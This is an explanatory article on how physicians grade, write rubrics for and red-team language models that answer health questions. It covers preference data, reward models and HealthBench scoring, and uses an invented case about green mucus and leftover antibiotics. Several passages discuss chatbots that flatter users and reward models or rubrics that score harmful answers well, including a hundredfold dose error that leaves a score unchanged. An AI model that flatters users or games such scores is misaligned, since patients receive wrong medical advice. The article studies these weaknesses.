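# Physician-written rubrics and expert review in training language models to answer health questions

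## Why developers ask physicians to judge health answers

A language model is a program that produces text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use one to answer any question people type, including questions about their health. In physician review, doctors judge or train such a model by grading its answers, correcting them, writing the grading criteria, or looking for questions that it answers dangerously. Developers pay for this work because the people who usually compare a model's answers mostly have no medical training, and many medical misconceptions are widely believed.

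In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of people who ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week at more than 230 million. By late July, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. The increase probably took longer than the five weeks between them, because the lower figure dates from January, when Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported it from OpenAI's own analysis of de-identified conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* also measures the growth from January.

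### How a model learns which answers people prefer

A model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. It picks up what people have written about colds, including both folk remedies and paediatric advice, but not a consistent way to reply to a worried parent. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers people. It commonly begins with people writing good replies to sample questions, which the model learns to imitate. These examples are slow to write, though, and do not show which of two passable replies is better.

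Preference data fill that gap. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, a person picks the best one, and the developer records the choice. This person is usually a lay rater, someone without medical training. The arrangements vary widely. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe three well-known collections in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

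No developer can ask a person about every answer a model might give, so the next step is to train a second model to predict the choices. This reward model gives each answer a number, the reward, and the usual formula ties the numbers to the raters' votes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The predicted vote is evenly split when the rewards are equal and becomes more lopsided as the gap between them widens. Training adjusts the rewards to make the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

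The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. Because the reward model replaces human judgment at this step, no person needs to read the answers. But its scores don't always match people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models used in place of human raters on pairs of answers that isolate features such as flattery and padding. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of the comparisons. The paper attributes this to ordinary training of this kind, which it says magnifies small quirks in the preference data.

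A preference record also contains little information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) objects that it includes the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the difference that decided the choice. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that many collection protocols never state what raters should look for, especially when the raters are experts, so the reward model has to infer the criteria from their choices.

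### Green mucus and leftover antibiotics

In an invented case, a parent writes that a four-year-old has had a cold for five days and that the mucus has turned green. The parent has antibiotics left over from an ear infection last winter and asks whether the child should start them. One answer warmly agrees, praises the parent's instincts, and says that green mucus means the infection has become bacterial and that starting early will speed recovery. The other answer explains that colour does not show a bacterial infection, lists the signs that should send the family to a doctor, and advises against using the leftover antibiotics.

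The evidence supports the second answer. The CDC tells American parents in *Are Antibiotics Needed For My Child's Runny Nose?* that antibiotics do not work on the viruses that cause colds, whatever the colour of the mucus. Some children with symptoms of acute sinusitis do benefit from antibiotics, but CIDRAP's *Trial suggests bacterial test could reduce antibiotics in kids with sinusitis* reports that in a randomised trial of children with these symptoms, the effect of treatment did not depend on mucus colour. On leftover antibiotics, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost 80% of pharmacies receive inappropriate antibiotic requests every day, reveals survey* quotes a lead pharmacist at the UK Health Security Agency advising people not to save them for future use.

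A child with a cold sometimes needs a doctor, so a good answer has to name warning signs. CommunityCare's *Children with URI* (2021), a handout for parents, lists a cough that has not improved in 14 days, sinus symptoms that last more than 10 days or that improve and then worsen, and nasal discharge with a fever of at least 102°F for several days in a row. An answer that only scolded the parent about antibiotics would be accurate but would leave out these signs.

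A survey of 3,024 people in England in March 2024 gives some idea of how many raters would see the fault in the warm answer (Gilham et al., 2025). Of these people, 71 per cent knew that antibiotics are not effective against colds, and 56 per cent rejected the statement that antibiotics always speed recovery, whatever the infection. The rest include people who answered "unsure". On ear infections, only 10 per cent gave the answer that the researchers counted as correct, which was that antibiotics do not work for most of them, and more than half thought antibiotics were effective.

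Parents with a sick child may hold such beliefs more strongly, or at least act on them. Iuhas, Galiș and colleagues (2025) questioned 400 parents of hospitalised children for *Misconceptions and Behavioral Risks in Parental Antibiotic Use on Romanian Children*. Of these parents, 35.8 per cent had given a child antibiotics during a cold to stop it getting worse, and 18.4 per cent thought they could keep leftover suspension for later. Romania has some of the highest antibiotic use in Europe, so these numbers will not apply to raters elsewhere. The finding about schooling is more widely relevant. Among parents with higher education, 65.6 per cent still held at least one misconception, compared with 98.1 per cent of those with primary schooling or none. A developer who hired only graduates would have fewer raters with such misconceptions, but would still have some.

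The data on mucus colour itself are poorer. *Adherence to Antibacterial Therapy and Associated Factors in Lower Respiratory Infections* reports that 65.6 per cent of a trial's control group thought antibiotics can treat coloured mucus, but these were patients with chest infections in a war-affected area, and given the wording, some of them may have been right about their own case.

### From a shared belief to a reward

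A rater who believes that green mucus means bacteria will find the warm answer kind and correct, and the careful one evasive or wrong. The rater picks the warm answer in good faith. The choice is recorded without noting whether the tone or the medical claim decided it. The reward model, fitted to many such records, gives higher rewards to similar answers, and reinforcement learning makes the language model produce more of them.

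Training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into a much stronger preference in the model. Suppose that 60 of every 100 raters prefer the warm answer. The formula above fits that split with a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift has a known ideal solution, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end by giving the warm one about 98 times in 100. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the factor depends on β, but training still moves the model towards the higher reward, and nothing holds it to the raters' 60–40 split. Adding more lay raters would not help, because it would average out careless errors but only measure the same 60 per cent more precisely.

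Majority voting favours the correct answer when most raters know it. If the 71 per cent in England who knew about colds all voted accordingly, the careful answer would win easily. A wrong answer can win when the raters who believe it, together with those swayed by a pleasant tone, outnumber the rest. This seems to be the case for questions about ear infections. It may also be the case for green mucus, though no good survey of raters settles it.

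Bhattacharjee and colleagues found limited support for a common explanation of chatbot flattery, that raters reward agreement as such. They had a language model score how far each answer in the three collections validated the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

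This somewhat weakens the explanation based on flattery but has little bearing on the one based on shared belief. A rater who thinks that green mucus calls for antibiotics rewards an answer that says so because it looks correct, not because it flatters the user. One small part of the same data even points the other way. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the pull towards the more agreeable answer was 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false and 3.4 points when it was true. The first figure rests on only 375 comparisons, none of them chosen for being about health, and nobody recorded what the annotators believed.

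### What a doctor in the rater's chair would and would not fix

The simplest remedy is to ask a physician to choose between the same two answers. This helps when the original rater lacked medical knowledge, provided the physician has it. It does less about the other weaknesses of preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters short of time rely on surface features, and that without an "unsure" option, their doubt is recorded as a preference. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard measures of quality. Physicians can rush too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that experts who judge citations also take lazy shortcuts, and suggests that clear rubrics might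 discourage this.

Developers therefore ask physicians for more than a choice between two answers. Physician review takes three main forms.

The first is grading, in which a physician reads an answer and marks whether it is accurate, complete, clear and suitably cautious, often with a note on what went wrong. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers this way, describing ideal behaviour and identifying how answers fail.

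The second is writing rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring answers to one particular question. Each criterion is a statement that a grader can mark as met or not met, and each carries points. For the parent's question, a physician might award points for "states that mucus colour does not show a bacterial infection" and "advises against using leftover antibiotics", and take points away for "encourages the parent to start the antibiotics". The rubric records why one answer is better than another, which the preference record leaves out. It also lets an automated grader, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion, apply the physician's judgment to answers the physician never saw. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations, works like this. OpenAI describes its rubrics mainly as a way to measure models, but a score computed by a machine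 can also serve as a reward in training.

Red-teaming, the third, means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail. A physician might have the parent mention in passing that the child is breathing fast, and check whether the model's answer is still about mucus. OpenAI uses the term differently for its health product, where red-team exercises test whether the system improperly shares connected medical data. OpenAI also says that physicians tested the product extensively before release, which is closer to the clinical sense of red-teaming.

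### The argument for physician review

The case for all this work rarely appears as an explicit argument. Written out, it needs at least seven premises, which the following sections test in turn:

1. Physicians judge health answers better than lay raters do.
2. Physicians can write that judgment down as criteria.
3. Physicians agree with one another about the criteria, and the criteria are true.
4. Training on the criteria changes how the model answers.
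5. The score cannot rise unless the answers get better.
6. Review reaches the dangerous failures and the range of questions that people ask.
7. Better answers help the people who ask for them.

If the first five are true, physician review makes a model's answers more truthful on questions like those physicians have reviewed. If the sixth is also true, the same applies to all the other questions people ask. If the seventh is false, the model could become more truthful without making patients any better off.

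The third premise contains two claims that are easy to confuse, that physicians agree and that they are right. Physicians can agree and still be wrong, and green mucus is an example. UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh (2023), whose researchers worked on the sinusitis trial, reports that the belief about colour is common among doctors as well as parents. A physician who held it could write it into a rubric in good faith, and the warm answer would then earn points with medical authority behind them.

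## Where physicians and lay raters disagree about the same answers

Hiring physicians to judge health answers makes sense only if they choose differently from lay raters, and choose better. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers is a simple way to test whether they choose differently. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 7,034 pairs in *ClinAlign*. Most of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay.

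The researchers pooled 103,575 questions, each with a pair of answers, from two public preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference. A language model then picked out the questions that need medical knowledge. Some are ordinary health questions, but others ask for help with exams, translation or insurance paperwork. Each pair already had a label showing which answer the original rater, usually an ordinary user, preferred. Three physicians then chose again, independently of one another.

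### How far apart the two groups are

All three physicians chose the same answer in 55.2 per cent of cases and split two to one in the rest. A physician's choice matched the original label only 60 to 64 per cent of the time.

These figures are hard to compare directly, because one describes three people and the other describes two. When three physicians are unanimous, any two of them agree. When they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees. The share of cases in which two physicians agree is therefore

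0.552 + 0.448 / 3 ≈ 0.70

Physicians disagree with the original rater on 36 to 40 of every 100 labels, and with each other on about 30. So physicians do choose differently from ordinary users, but much of the difference would also appear between any two physicians.

The percentages also look high because there are only two answers to choose from. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

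κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, two physicians who agree 70 per cent of the time have a kappa of about 0.40, while a physician and the original label have a kappa of 0.20 to 0.28. The gap between these pairs looks larger in kappa than in percentage agreement.

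Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for the three physicians together, which is slightly too high for a choice between two answers. With two options, chance agreement within a group is at least 50 per cent, so agreement of 70 per cent allows a kappa of at most 0.40. The researchers may have used a different formula, or the physicians may have had a third option, such as calling a tie. If they called a tie about 7 per cent of the time and otherwise chose each answer equally often, kappa would be 0.47. Some cases would then probably have split three ways, but the paper reports no such cases and never mentions ties. If only the original raters could call a tie, some of the mismatches would come from the voting form, and the real gap between them and the physicians would be smaller than it looks.

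*ClinAlign* attributes the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. Carelessness could also produce it, even if nobody held a false belief about medicine. Suppose that each pair has one better answer, and that everyone tries to pick it but sometimes makes a mistake, independently of the others. Physicians who picked it 82 per cent of the time would agree with one another about 70 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A lay rater who picked it 66 to 72 per cent of the time would agree with a physician 60 to 64 per cent of the time.

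Collecting many lay votes on each pair could help show whether lay raters disagree with physicians because of careless mistakes or a shared belief. A majority vote cancels out careless mistakes but not a shared belief, so a shift towards the physicians' choice would suggest carelessness. *ClinAlign* compares the physicians' choices with one existing label per pair, so its results fit either explanation.

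### Errors, caution and taste

Systematic disagreement can have several causes. One is a factual error that only the physician catches, as with the green mucus.

Now suppose both answers to the parent are accurate, but one says to watch for warning signs and the other says to see a doctor tomorrow, just to be safe. A physician who has seen a cold turn out to be pneumonia might prefer the second answer. A physician with a full waiting room, or a parent who would lose a day's pay, might prefer the first. They disagree about how much weight safety should have. If both answers instead gave the same facts and advice, one in four friendly paragraphs and the other in three dry sentences, choosing between them would be a matter of taste.

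Only the missed error involves a misconception. When a physician's label overrides a parent's view about caution or tone, it replaces one person's priorities with another's, and training on that label doesn't make the model more truthful. Using the physician's priorities may still be desirable, especially where safety is concerned, but that is a different benefit from the truthfulness used to argue for physician review.

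*ClinAlign* does not show how many of its disagreements come from each of these causes, because its labels record which answer each rater chose but not why. When physicians later revised the scoring criteria for the same pairs, many of their edits went beyond correcting facts and changed the emphasis on safety or the style of communication. So physicians' preferences partly reflect caution and taste, though nobody measured how much.

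People can also agree on which answer is better while disagreeing about which answers contain factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators labelled beginner, advanced and expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's advice about medicines in 70 cases. They preferred the physician's answer almost every time, and their agreement on this preference was 0.943 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Their agreement about which answers contained factual errors was only 0.486. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Preference labels from these evaluators would show strong agreement without revealing their disagreement about factual errors.

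Tone clearly affects lay ratings. Online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* rated a chatbot's answers above physicians' answers for empathy, quality and trust. The chatbot's answers contained more validation, structure and praise for seeking help, and fewer direct instructions. Participants also found an answer more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, whoever the real author was. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, volunteers without medical training scored chatbots higher than urologists for the features and tone of their answers. They also preferred the chatbots, giving them an average rank of 2.6, against 3.9 for the urologists (lower is better).

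Such results show that a rater can have strong reasons for a choice that have nothing to do with medicine, so disagreement with a physician's label is weak evidence of a medical mistake. The preferred answers could be more accurate than the others, less accurate or equally accurate.

### Inaccurate answers that lay raters accept

Better evidence about missed errors comes from studies in which lay people rate answers that physicians have already checked. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer patients. They generated new answers with GPT-3, an older and much weaker model than those people use today. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers used these judgments to sort the answers into high and low accuracy.

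In one experiment, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They judged 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy AI answers, and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. Average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale, in the same order, were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85. Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers slightly less than the high-accuracy ones, but about as much as the doctors' answers.

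Clarity may explain part of this. Participants said they understood the AI answers better, and some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors and tangled sentences. Length does not explain it, because the three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in word count. They also did not differ significantly in emotional tone, as measured by a computer program.

The experiment shows that lay people are poor at noticing what physicians doubt, but the figure of 87 per cent is not the rate at which they would accept a dangerous falsehood. An answer counted as low accuracy if one physician said "yes" to its accuracy and the other three said "maybe", so the low-accuracy group included doubtful answers as well as false ones. The physicians who set the accuracy labels may also have been too strict. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from doctors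 and which from AI, and scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy.

*But it sounded confident* found more variation. Its participants mostly agreed with accurate chatbot advice. They were sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but a notable share accepted it in others. The study suggests automation bias, the tendency to trust information because it comes from a machine. But that alone would not easily explain why the same people doubted the chatbot in one scenario and believed it in another. Differences in what they already knew might explain this, since people can reject a false statement about a condition they understand and accept one that matches a common belief, as with green mucus.

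Lay raters can also be critical of a chatbot's answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages involved medical decisions, 49 per cent of the ratings of the chatbot's replies were in the two lowest categories of trust, compared with 7 per cent for the physicians' replies. The panel also rated the chatbot's replies to these messages as less complete. For messages that only asked for patient education, the panel found no significant difference in trust or completeness.

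*Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, an early survey of 392 people, found that trust in chatbots fell as the health questions became more complex. Being more cautious about complex questions is sensible, but it gives a rater little help in deciding which of two chatbot answers is wrong.

Recent models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have to notice subtler ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three 2025 models to 30 questions posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Five physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1 per cent of their ratings for each model, but still rated the models clearly differently on accuracy, completeness and how urgently the answers told people to seek care. Ten lay participants rated all three models favourably and about equally.

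The comparison is rough, partly because the two groups answered different questions. The lay participants, half of them undergraduates, rated how useful, clear and trustworthy the answers were. The researchers also limited the length of one model's answers, which may have made it look less complete to the physicians. Still, the result suggests that lay raters are especially likely to miss omissions. They can at least doubt a false statement they see, but a parent who has never heard that fast breathing matters will not notice that an answer fails to mention it.

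The studies by Shekar and by Afolabi are limited as tests of the first premise because both use physicians' ratings as the standard of accuracy. Their results can show that lay people miss what physicians see, but not that the physicians are right. If the physicians shared the belief about green mucus, a lay participant who trusted the careful answer would count as fooled. An independent test would need answers whose accuracy had been checked against trials or good guidelines, with both groups rating them blind.

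### What lay raters may judge better

A reasonable objection to treating the physician's choice as correct is that health answers are for patients, who know better than physicians whether an answer makes sense to them and addresses what they asked. The physicians in *ClinAlign* judged answers to strangers' questions and couldn't ask what the person already knew or was worried about, whereas the voters in Chatbot Arena had asked the questions themselves. In some cases where the physicians disagreed with the original label, the user may have been the better judge.

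Afolabi and colleagues found that the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay participants to understand. Each exception an answer mentions can raise a physician's rating while making the answer harder for a lay reader to follow. For Google's Gemini, however, lay participants had more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With only 30 answers per model and many possible correlations between the two groups' ratings, either result could be due to chance.

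In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialist physicians and three patients rated the same answers on the same scales. The 263 questions came from a Chinese book about inflammatory bowel disease, written mainly by specialists. The evaluators compared the book's answers with answers collected in 2023 from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They preferred ChatGPT in 48.4 per cent of their choices. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, but the physicians rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients' accuracy ratings leaned slightly towards ChatGPT.

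This looks like the pattern the first premise predicts, but the evidence is thin. The physicians' preference had a P value of .02, and Yan and colleagues dismiss a difference in empathy with a P value of .03 after allowing for the number of tests. They also excluded patients who had read the book, but report no such condition for the physicians, who worked in the same specialty and may have recognised the text. Yan and colleagues recommend that patients take part in writing and evaluating health information. Their patients had lived with the disease for over a year, so they were well suited to this and probably knew more about the disease than the average lay rater.

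Together, these studies support the premise that physicians judge some aspects of health answers better than lay raters do. Physicians are probably better at noticing false statements and omitted warnings, at least in fields they know. Their views on caution deserve weight because they have seen what happens when people wait too long, but patients bear the burden of an unnecessary visit. When physicians rate clarity, they are mostly guessing how someone else will read the answer.

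Even for clarity, lay ratings have limits, because a reader can misunderstand an answer and still find it clear. Participants in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.48 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.58 they gave for the high-accuracy ones. A more useful test would be to have the parent read the answer about green mucus and then say which signs would send the child to a doctor. A physician could check that reply against the answer.

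## How physicians write and weight the criteria

The second premise of the argument for physician review is that physicians can express their judgement of an answer as written criteria. HealthBench is the best-known attempt to do this.

### What a HealthBench rubric contains

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The rubrics for its 5,000 conversations contain 48,562 different criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a Chinese test at Alibaba, say in *ClinConsensus* that models generated most of HealthBench's conversations and that some prompts came from red-teaming or search queries. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply.

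The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive for something a good answer does and negative for an error or a risk. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics from 3,474 conversations to grade Google's AI search summaries. Those rubrics have 28,962 criteria for content an answer should show, about eight per conversation, and 12,218 for content it should avoid, about three or four per conversation. The shortest rubric had 2 criteria and the longest had 48.

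Every criterion belongs to one of five axes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the test that anyone can run, puts 39 per cent of the criteria under completeness, 33 per cent under accuracy, 16 per cent under context awareness, 8 per cent under communication quality and 4 per cent under instruction following. For the parent's question, a criterion about mucus colour would test accuracy, one about warning signs would test completeness, and one about asking how the child is breathing might test context awareness. The argument that physician review makes answers more truthful rests mainly on the accuracy criteria, which make up only about a third of the total, although a missing warning can mislead a parent as badly as a false statement.

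Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but the 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across many. One of them concerns referring emergencies to urgent care. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, consensus criteria made up 15 per cent of all criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians still disagreed about whether an answer met a consensus criterion in 22.5 per cent of graded cases.

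### Scoring the two answers about green mucus

The automated grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judges each criterion separately. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations, state the rule that turns these decisions into a score:

score = (points of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points in the rubric)

A negative criterion counts only when an answer makes the error it describes. The score's denominator includes only positive points, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

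Suppose a physician writes four criteria for the parent's question. The points here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Warm answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against using the leftover antibiotics | +8 | not met | met |
| States that mucus colour does not show a bacterial infection | +6 | not met | met |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | +4 | met | not met |
| Encourages the parent to start the antibiotics | −9 | met | not met |
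| Total, out of 18 | | −5 | 14 |
| Score | | −0.28 | 0.78 |

Even if 90 of every 100 lay raters preferred the warm answer, the careful one would still rank first under the rubric, because the raters' preferences aren't part of the score. The physician assigned kindness 4 points. For the warm answer to win, kindness would have to be worth more than 23 points, which is the 14 that the careful answer earns plus the 9 that the warm answer loses, but the scale only goes up to 10.

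The careful answer lost points on the rubric only because it didn't address the parent's worry. Adding one kind sentence about that worry at the start would raise its score to 1.

Published descriptions of the rule differ on scores below zero. Hisada and colleagues, like Inspect Evals, clip only a model's average score to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative score on one answer can lower the average. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips every answer's score. The warm answer would then score 0, the same as a harmless but useless answer, so dangerous advice would count as no worse than no advice.

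### What the points mean

Physicians decide by judgement how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing test, objects that people weight HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for ranking one above another. It instead derives its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines.

Other tests keep human authors but give them more guidance. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, tells rubric writers to set points by clinical and informational importance. *PRBench* (2025), which is not about medicine, defines the point levels in words. An answer that misses a criterion worth +8 to +10 does not adequately address the question. An error worth −4 to −7 weakens an answer that is still broadly valid, and an error worth −8 to −10 makes it invalid, harmful or unethical. On that scale, encouraging the parent to start the antibiotics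 would be among the worst errors.

The exact points hardly matter when one answer is better on almost everything, as in the green mucus example, but they can change the ranking when two answers are each partly right. Suppose one answer is kind and explains mucus colour but never mentions the leftover antibiotics, while another only advises against using them. With the points in the table, the first scores 10/18, or 0.56, and the second scores 8/18, or 0.44. Another physician could agree on all the medical facts but give 10 points to the advice and 5 to the explanation. The scores would then be 9/19 and 10/19, reversing the order.

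The formula can also make a grave error look small. PRBench describes such an error as fatal to an answer, but the formula only deducts points for it. The −9 lowers the warm answer's score by 0.5 because the rubric has only 18 positive points. In a rubric with 45, an error of the same weight would lower the score by 0.2. An answer that earned all 45 and made that error would score 36/45, or 0.80, slightly more than the careful answer's 0.78.

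Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring compensatory, because strong parts of an answer can make up for weak ones. Their Chinese test instead gives every question 30 criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. Credit rises in equal steps from 1/21 for 10 criteria to full credit for all 30. They wanted this scoring to stop answers from earning credit for a few scattered points while leaving out key safety checks.

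Scattered points are a problem. Across 11 models, answers met 60.2 per cent of the generic criteria that recur throughout the test, such as those on disclaimers and general communication, but only 38.8 per cent of the criteria about the particular case. However, the threshold does not account for how serious a failure is, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that met 29 of 30 criteria, failing only the one about a lethal dose, would get 20/21 of the credit. Weights let a physician specify how much worse that failure is, although adding up the points then dilutes its effect.

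### Three ways to write a rubric

For HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation from their own reading of the question, without a model's suggestions to accept or reject. Hisada and colleagues mention inconsistencies between criteria in the original HealthBench, and see this as a risk whenever several physicians write criteria independently and the criteria are then pooled. If two physicians word the same demand differently and both versions stay in the rubric, an answer gains or loses points twice for one behaviour.

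At least three physicians worked on each HealthBench Professional rubric over three phases. In each of this newer test's 525 tasks, a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the tasks cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and doctors wrote the conversations. About a third come from red-teaming by doctors, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the test in a larger collection, reports a score adjusted for length because longer answers can influence automated grading.

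Having more physicians work on each rubric gives more chances to catch a duplicate criterion, an omission or a badly chosen weight. But physicians who revise a colleague's criteria have already read them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between physicians who wrote their criteria separately.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu and colleagues had physicians revise rubrics drafted by a model. After three physicians had voted on each pair of answers, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the question, both answers and the majority's choice. They asked it for 7 to 20 criteria that a reader could check directly in an answer. One physician then flagged incorrect criteria, clarified vague ones and pointed out missing ones. A second physician audited the changes and the updated rubric. They repeated these steps until they agreed. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the rubric in a standard format, with instructions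 to keep the approved content.

Of the 7,034 rubrics, 75.3 per cent needed one loop, 15.4 per cent needed two and 9.3 per cent needed three. None needed more.

The drafting instructions asked for criteria in positive form only, and the format had no place for points, so the physicians could not write deductions. "Encourages the parent to start the antibiotics" would have to become something like "does not encourage the parent to start the antibiotics". If that were worth +9 in the example, the careful answer would score 23/27, or 0.85, and the warm one 4/27, or 0.15. Their order stays the same, but a blank page would score 9/27, or 0.33, for not giving the bad advice. With a deduction instead, a blank page would earn nothing for leaving that advice out.

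### Whether a draft steers the physician

People who start from someone else's suggestion tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A physician who corrects a draft may fix its errors without noticing what it lacks. *ClinAlign*'s loop counts do not show whether this happened. If a rubric needed one loop, two physicians agreed on it after a single round of changes, but the paper does not report how large those changes were. A high rate of early agreement could therefore result from either good drafts or deferential reviewers.

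The short time physicians spent on each rubric is some reason for concern. Lyu and colleagues report a total of 632.2 hours of physician work, or about 5.4 minutes per rubric. If two physicians read the rubric in every loop, each reading took about two minutes on average, and less if the total includes the earlier voting. A physician can strike out a plainly wrong criterion in two minutes, but needs longer to work out what a good answer should contain and check whether the draft covers it.

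Another difficulty is that the physicians voted before GPT-5.1 proposed the reasons. A physician might prefer the careful answer about mucus because it discourages taking leftover antibiotics, then read a draft whose criteria are clear structure and a list of warning signs, and approve them because they are reasonable. The rubric would then be consistent with the vote but might leave out the physician's actual reason for it.

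Models that Lyu and colleagues trained on the physician-corrected rubrics scored higher on HealthBench than models trained on the drafts. The corrections therefore improved the drafts by HealthBench's standard, but the comparison doesn't measure how close the corrected rubrics came to what the physicians would have written themselves.

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japanese medicine and cite sources for its changes. A specialist then reviewed each criterion. The specialists adopted the model's proposal for 80.7 per cent of the criteria, kept a plain translation for 14.5 per cent and rewrote 4.4 per cent from scratch. Because a single specialist might be swayed by the model's draft, two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing whether the model or a specialist had written each criterion. Both approved 93.6 per cent of the criteria without changes.

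The reviewers flagged 5.0 per cent of the criteria that came from the model's drafts and 6.7 per cent of those that specialists had rewritten. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists rewrote only 45 criteria, about three of which were flagged, and they probably rewrote the hardest ones. Hiding a criterion's origin also prevents only the influence of knowing that a machine wrote it, since reviewers still start from the machine's text.

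The Japanese drafts were also easier to get right than those in *ClinAlign*, because the model was adapting criteria that physicians had already written. It had to keep the original points and their signs. Hisada and colleagues conclude that such drafts reliably handle routine substitutions, such as replacing a foreign emergency number, but that changes to the structure or weights need a specialist.

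Researchers could measure anchoring directly by assigning the same questions at random to physicians with a draft and physicians with a blank page, then comparing what each group left out. Until someone does this, a high acceptance rate is evidence that physicians find a model's criteria acceptable, but not that the criteria express their own judgement.

### False sentences that no criterion mentions

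Suppose the careful answer about green mucus also tells the parent to double the usual dose of paracetamol if the child has a fever. Its score stays at 0.78 because none of the four criteria concerns paracetamol. The physician who wrote them was thinking about antibiotics, because the parent had asked about those.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to medical questions and had another model insert a single error into each. The errors came from 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. The model inserted the errors without using the rubric's criteria, so it could neither target nor avoid what the criteria covered. The researchers then scored each original answer and its altered version with the same rubric and grader.

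On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, an answer and a version of it containing an error often received the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. The rubrics worked best when a criterion explicitly checked the fact that the error changed, and worst on errors that the rubric's writer could not have anticipated.

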